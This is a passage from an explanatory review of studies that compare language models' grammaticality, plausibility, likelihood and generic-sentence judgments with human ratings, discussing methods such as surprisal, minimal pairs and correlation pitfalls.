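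These correlations are less informative than they look, because half the sentences were grammatical and half were ungrammatical. Suppose people accepted every grammatical sentence 90% of the time and every ungrammatical one 30% of the time, and the surprisal difference was always −5 for grammatical sentences and +5 for ungrammatical ones. The correlation would be exactly −1, even though the model's scores only separated the two groups. Showing that surprisal tracks finer differences in acceptance would require calculating the correlation within each group.

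Hu and colleagues also pointed out that people disagreed with the labels. Dentella and colleagues had marked "themselves" as an error when it refers to one person, but some participants accepted all of those sentences. The researchers had also labelled sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" ungrammatical, but participants accepted them in 43% of their judgments. A model's accuracy against a linguist's labels is therefore not the same as its agreement with people.

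Finally, in the original comparison, people had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could reply freely. When Hu and colleagues instructed the models to respond with C or N, the bias towards accepting sentences disappeared in text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but remained in text-davinci-002. This shows that the bias depended heavily on the format. Both davinci models were still near chance, so removing the bias from text-davinci-003 didn't make it a good judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people by the original labels.

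### The charge of double standards

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered in the same journal that the letter held people and models to different standards. They had made the argument at greater length a few months earlier in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). There they objected that people had to say whether a single sentence was grammatical, while the models only had to rank two matched sentences, a comparison people don't need in order to recognise an error.

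To put the models under the same rule, the researchers looked for a surprisal threshold that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, close to the models' accuracy when asked (59.0% and 55.6%). The same analysis of Hu and Frank's 13 base models on two sets of sentences gave results from 55% to 61%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each threshold to fit the sentences it was tested on.

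The objection is right that a researcher can't use string probability to call a single sentence grammatical, and that a score near 100% on matched pairs doesn't mean a model judges sentences as people do. But the failure of the threshold is weak evidence about what the models had learned, because raw surprisal also reflects length and word frequency. The tests of grammar probes showed that classifiers trained on hidden states do better on unpaired sentences, so a model can contain useful information about grammar even when a probability threshold works poorly.

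Leivada and colleagues anticipate this point and argue that a model that needs a matched sentence to tell good sentences from bad already differs from people. That would be true if the model had no other way to make the judgment. But the threshold tests only one number computed from the model's output, and GPT-4's answers to the C or N question show that at least one model could judge single sentences when asked.

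Leivada and colleagues also examined those answers and found that some replies from the davinci models ignored the question. Hu and colleagues had counted one of these, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a C, and had left out another that contained neither letter. When Leivada and colleagues counted all such replies as wrong, people were more accurate than both davinci models. This correction to the scoring changes the argument little, since the letter had already reported that those two models were near chance. Leivada and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 may have done better because the test sentences, which had been online for some time, were in their training data. That is possible, but they give no direct evidence for it.

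Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the mistake of ignoring factors that can make a competent model perform badly "auxiliary oversight". Testing models on matched pairs protects against that mistake, but if people judged single sentences, the researcher can no longer say that both did the same task. A fairer design would have both people and models choose between matched sentences and judge single ones, and would record the margins.

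The choice matters more for plausibility than for grammar, because linguists can often use pairs of sentences, while people who study plausibility often want to know how plausible a single sentence is.

### Plausibility ratings from GPT-4

Before psycholinguists compare reading times for two kinds of sentence, they ask people to rate the sentences' plausibility and discard unsuitable ones. In 2024, Amouyal and colleagues tested whether language models could do this rating. They used four sets of sentences that people had already rated, and sampled 20 ratings per sentence from each model on a scale from 1 to 7. The prompts contained 21 or 28 examples with their scores.

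The table shows the results for GPT-4 with examples chosen to resemble each set. The last column applies the correction for split-half reliability.

| Sentences | Example | GPT-4's correlation with people | Split-half correlation | Corrected ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversals in longer sentences | The park ranger documented which hunter the eagle had shot | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.985 |
| Many different structures | The suspect changed the file | 0.852 | 0.898 | 0.973 |
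| Mostly passives | The shirt had been recently sharpened | 0.806 | 0.868 | 0.964 |
| Short, plausible sentences | The nurse fetched the patient | 0.778 | 0.912 | 0.977 |

Amouyal and colleagues treat the split-half correlation as a rough upper bound and describe GPT-4 as usually only a few points below it. With the correction, the gap grows from 0.03–0.13 to 0.07–0.20. GPT-4's ratings were good but had more room for improvement than the original comparison suggests.

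GPT-4 did best on the role reversals, where every other model did poorly. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5's correlation with human judgments was only 0.52 on these sentences, and LLaMA 65B's was 0.20. Half of the sentences were clearly implausible, so a model that understood who did what to whom could get a high correlation just by separating them from the rest. In the set where GPT-4 did worst, all the sentences were plausible and differed only in how plausible they were.

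The same contrast appeared when the researchers used the ratings to select plausible sentences. They fitted a line from GPT-4's ratings to human ratings on three of the sets and applied it to the fourth. They then set a cut-off and checked how many of the sentences that passed were also plausible to people. In two sets, nearly all were, even when the cut-off kept most of the plausible sentences. With the passives, about half the plausible sentences could be kept before the share of wrong choices rose above 10–20%. Implausible sentences were easier to identify than plausible ones.

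It was much harder to match sentences for plausibility, as some experiments require. For example, "The nurse fetched the patient" and "The nurse fetched the intern" should be about equally plausible. The researchers used 40 pairs of this kind and GPT-3.5, whose ratings correlated best with people's on these sentences (0.792). But the difference between the model's ratings of the two sentences in a pair had a correlation of only 0.312 with the difference between people's ratings, and no cut-off separated matched pairs from unmatched ones well.

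A correlation of 0.79 between model scores and human ratings can hide a model's failure to distinguish matched sentences, because most of the correlation may come from differences between pairs. Suppose people rate two sentences about a nurse 6.2 and 5.8, and two about a chef 3.1 and 2.6. If a model gives 6 to both nurse sentences and 3 to both chef sentences, its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the human ratings, although it detects no difference within either pair. Researchers who plan to compare matched sentences should therefore also correlate the model's within-pair differences with those in the human ratings.

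GPT-4's ratings also varied far less than people's, even at a sampling temperature of 1.5. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text by many authors gives something like an average opinion. If each of its ratings were the average of N people's, the variance would be N times smaller:

N = variance of human ratings / variance of model ratings

With standard deviations of 1.5 for people and 0.5 for the model, N would be 9. A large N isn't evidence that the model has averaged anything, because any model with a narrow enough spread would produce one, even if it were consistently wrong.

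### Events that people rate near zero

Amouyal and colleagues compared model ratings with human ratings. When the model's score is a log-probability instead, its scale has a different shape from the human rating scale, which is easiest to see with very unlikely events. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu and colleagues had 50 people rate likelihood with a slider and converted its position to a number from 0 to 100.

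Surprisal predicted these ratings well. The researchers measured each ending's mean surprisal per token in five neural models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, and it remained a strong predictor after they controlled for how common the ending was. A sixth model, which only counted how often word sequences occur in 2.6 trillion tokens of text, predicted the ratings much less well. So the neural models had learned more than which word sequences are frequent.

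People rated nearly all the impossible and inconceivable events close to zero, but surprisal varied widely among these events. The table shows real human means and invented surprisals.

| Event | Mean human rating | Surprisal | Straight-line prediction | S-shaped prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 92.2 | 2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
| Improbable | 45.6 | 6 | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| Impossible | 5.0 | 10 | 21.5 | 6.0 |
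| Inconceivable | 4.2 | 14 | −8.9 | 0.5 |

The best straight line rates the impossible event four times too high and gives the inconceivable one a negative rating, which the slider doesn't allow. An S-shaped curve flattens out at both ends of the scale:

predicted rating = 100 / (1 + e^(0.65 × surprisal − 3.74))

A difference of 4 in surprisal corresponds to 46 points between the probable and improbable events, but to fewer than 6 points between the impossible and inconceivable ones. A Spearman correlation wouldn't solve this problem. It doesn't assume a linear relationship, but it would still compare the models' ranking with tiny differences among ratings of 3, 4 and 5, which are mostly noise.

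Not all the variation near zero is error by the models. On average, every neural model assigned higher surprisal to inconceivable events than to impossible ones, even though the inconceivable events ended in more common phrases. The models' scores would therefore look partly wrong when compared with people's likelihood ratings, but largely right when compared with the categories into which people sorted the same events.

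### Generic sentences, where asking works better

In tests with minimal pairs, log-probabilities usually matched people's judgments better than small models' answers did. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for generics, which are statements about a kind of thing, such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". People don't judge these by frequency alone. They accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes.

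The human data are average ratings of 84 generics, from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). The researchers asked six instruction-tuned models a closely matching question with a closely matching scale. They also computed two measures that don't involve asking a question. One is the mean log-probability of the property after the subject, such as "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". The other is the SLOR of the whole sentence, which adjusts for length and word frequency. The table shows the correlations with people's ratings.

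| Model | Answer | Mean log-probability of the property | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

In every model, the forced answers were closer to people's ratings than the log-probabilities were. Abassy and colleagues think the log-probabilities do worse because the generics have no words in common, so the scores also reflect word frequency, word length and how often people write such statements. Most of these effects cancel within a minimal pair, but all of them remain in a correlation across unrelated sentences.

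A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let a sentence's log-probability be the sum of a part x that follows people's ratings exactly and an unrelated part n. If their standard deviations are σₓ and σₙ, the correlation with people's ratings is

r = σₓ / √(σₓ² + σₙ²)

If the unrelated part has twice the standard deviation of the part that matters, r is 0.45, about what the researchers found. The same log-probabilities would rank every minimal pair correctly if n were equal for both sentences in each pair. Log-probability from the same model can therefore be an excellent measure within pairs but a mediocre one across sentences.

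SLOR adjusts for length and frequency, so it should have helped if those were the main problem, but it did worse than the mean log-probability in all six models. It may overcorrect the scores of recent models. It also includes the probability of the subject, which has little to do with whether the statement is acceptable, and it doesn't remove reporting bias.

The models' ability to answer questions also matters. Several of them are newer than the models in earlier comparisons, many of which failed to answer sensibly. But results for Mistral 7B suggest that this isn't the only reason ratings do better here. In Kauf and colleagues' test of role swaps, log-probabilities did better than ratings for an instruction-tuned version of that model, whereas here the ratings do much better. The versions may differ, but the design of the test probably explains much of the reversal. Writing a matched partner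 for each generic and scoring the pairs by both measures would show how much.

Taking the probability-weighted mean of the possible ratings, instead of the rating the model writes, would have made little difference. In a larger set of generics, the two acceptability measures correlated at 0.87 to 0.99, depending on the model. The log-probabilities therefore do worse because they score the sentence itself, not because they use probabilities.

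Larger models didn't clearly do better. On the 64 generics that describe a feature, Gemma 2 9B's answers correlated at 0.83 with people's ratings, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4.1 and 0.68 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reasoning model from September 2026. With so few items, only the larger differences mean much.

A high correlation also doesn't show that models and people judge for the same reasons. The best predictor of a model's acceptability rating was usually its rating of the statement's factual accuracy. All the models agreed with people that most engineers are male, yet they rejected "Engineers are male" as inaccurate. People were nearly neutral about "Ducks are female", which almost every model rejected. Both rejections are defensible, but they show that the models applied a stricter standard of truth than the participants.

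### Likelihoods in the middle of the scale

The generics study compares models with average ratings. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, February 2026) compares the whole distribution of answers, using events that are neither certain nor absurd. The researchers took 105 items from COPA, the test of likely causes and effects, and separated each item's two possible effects to get 210 inferences. For example, if there was an accident on the highway, how likely is it that traffic was worse than usual?

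Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100. The researchers then asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same question and sampled 30 answers per inference. The people and the models got the same guide to using the scale. The study doesn't measure log-probabilities, partly because most of these models don't return them and partly because the models' answers depend on the reasoning they write first.

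Kamath and colleagues had 30 new participants rate 30 of the inferences to find out how closely one group's ratings match another's. The new mean ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. With another 30 people and slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. Average human ratings are thus very reproducible here, including those in the middle of the scale.

The models agreed with people about inferences that were very likely or very unlikely, but not about those in between, because the models rarely gave answers near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 gave such answers more often than the others, but still rarely. The correlation across all 210 inferences could easily be high despite this disagreement, because the clear cases at both ends would raise it.

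An average rating of 50 could come from two groups with opposite views, in which case no single answer would represent people well. Kamath and colleagues tested for this and found no inference whose ratings showed clear evidence of more than one peak. People's ratings clustered around one value, though they were more spread out for uncertain events than for obvious ones. The models therefore failed to match an intermediate judgment that people really held.

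The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Gemini 3's were less spread out on all 210 inferences, and the other models almost never matched the human spread. Changing the settings didn't remove this difference. At higher temperatures, models often began to produce endless random text before their ratings became as varied as people's. Asking them to answer as different personas had little effect. More reasoning also had little effect, and it never changed a model's median rating by a statistically significant amount. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the distribution closer to the human one, but the new group of participants was still much closer.
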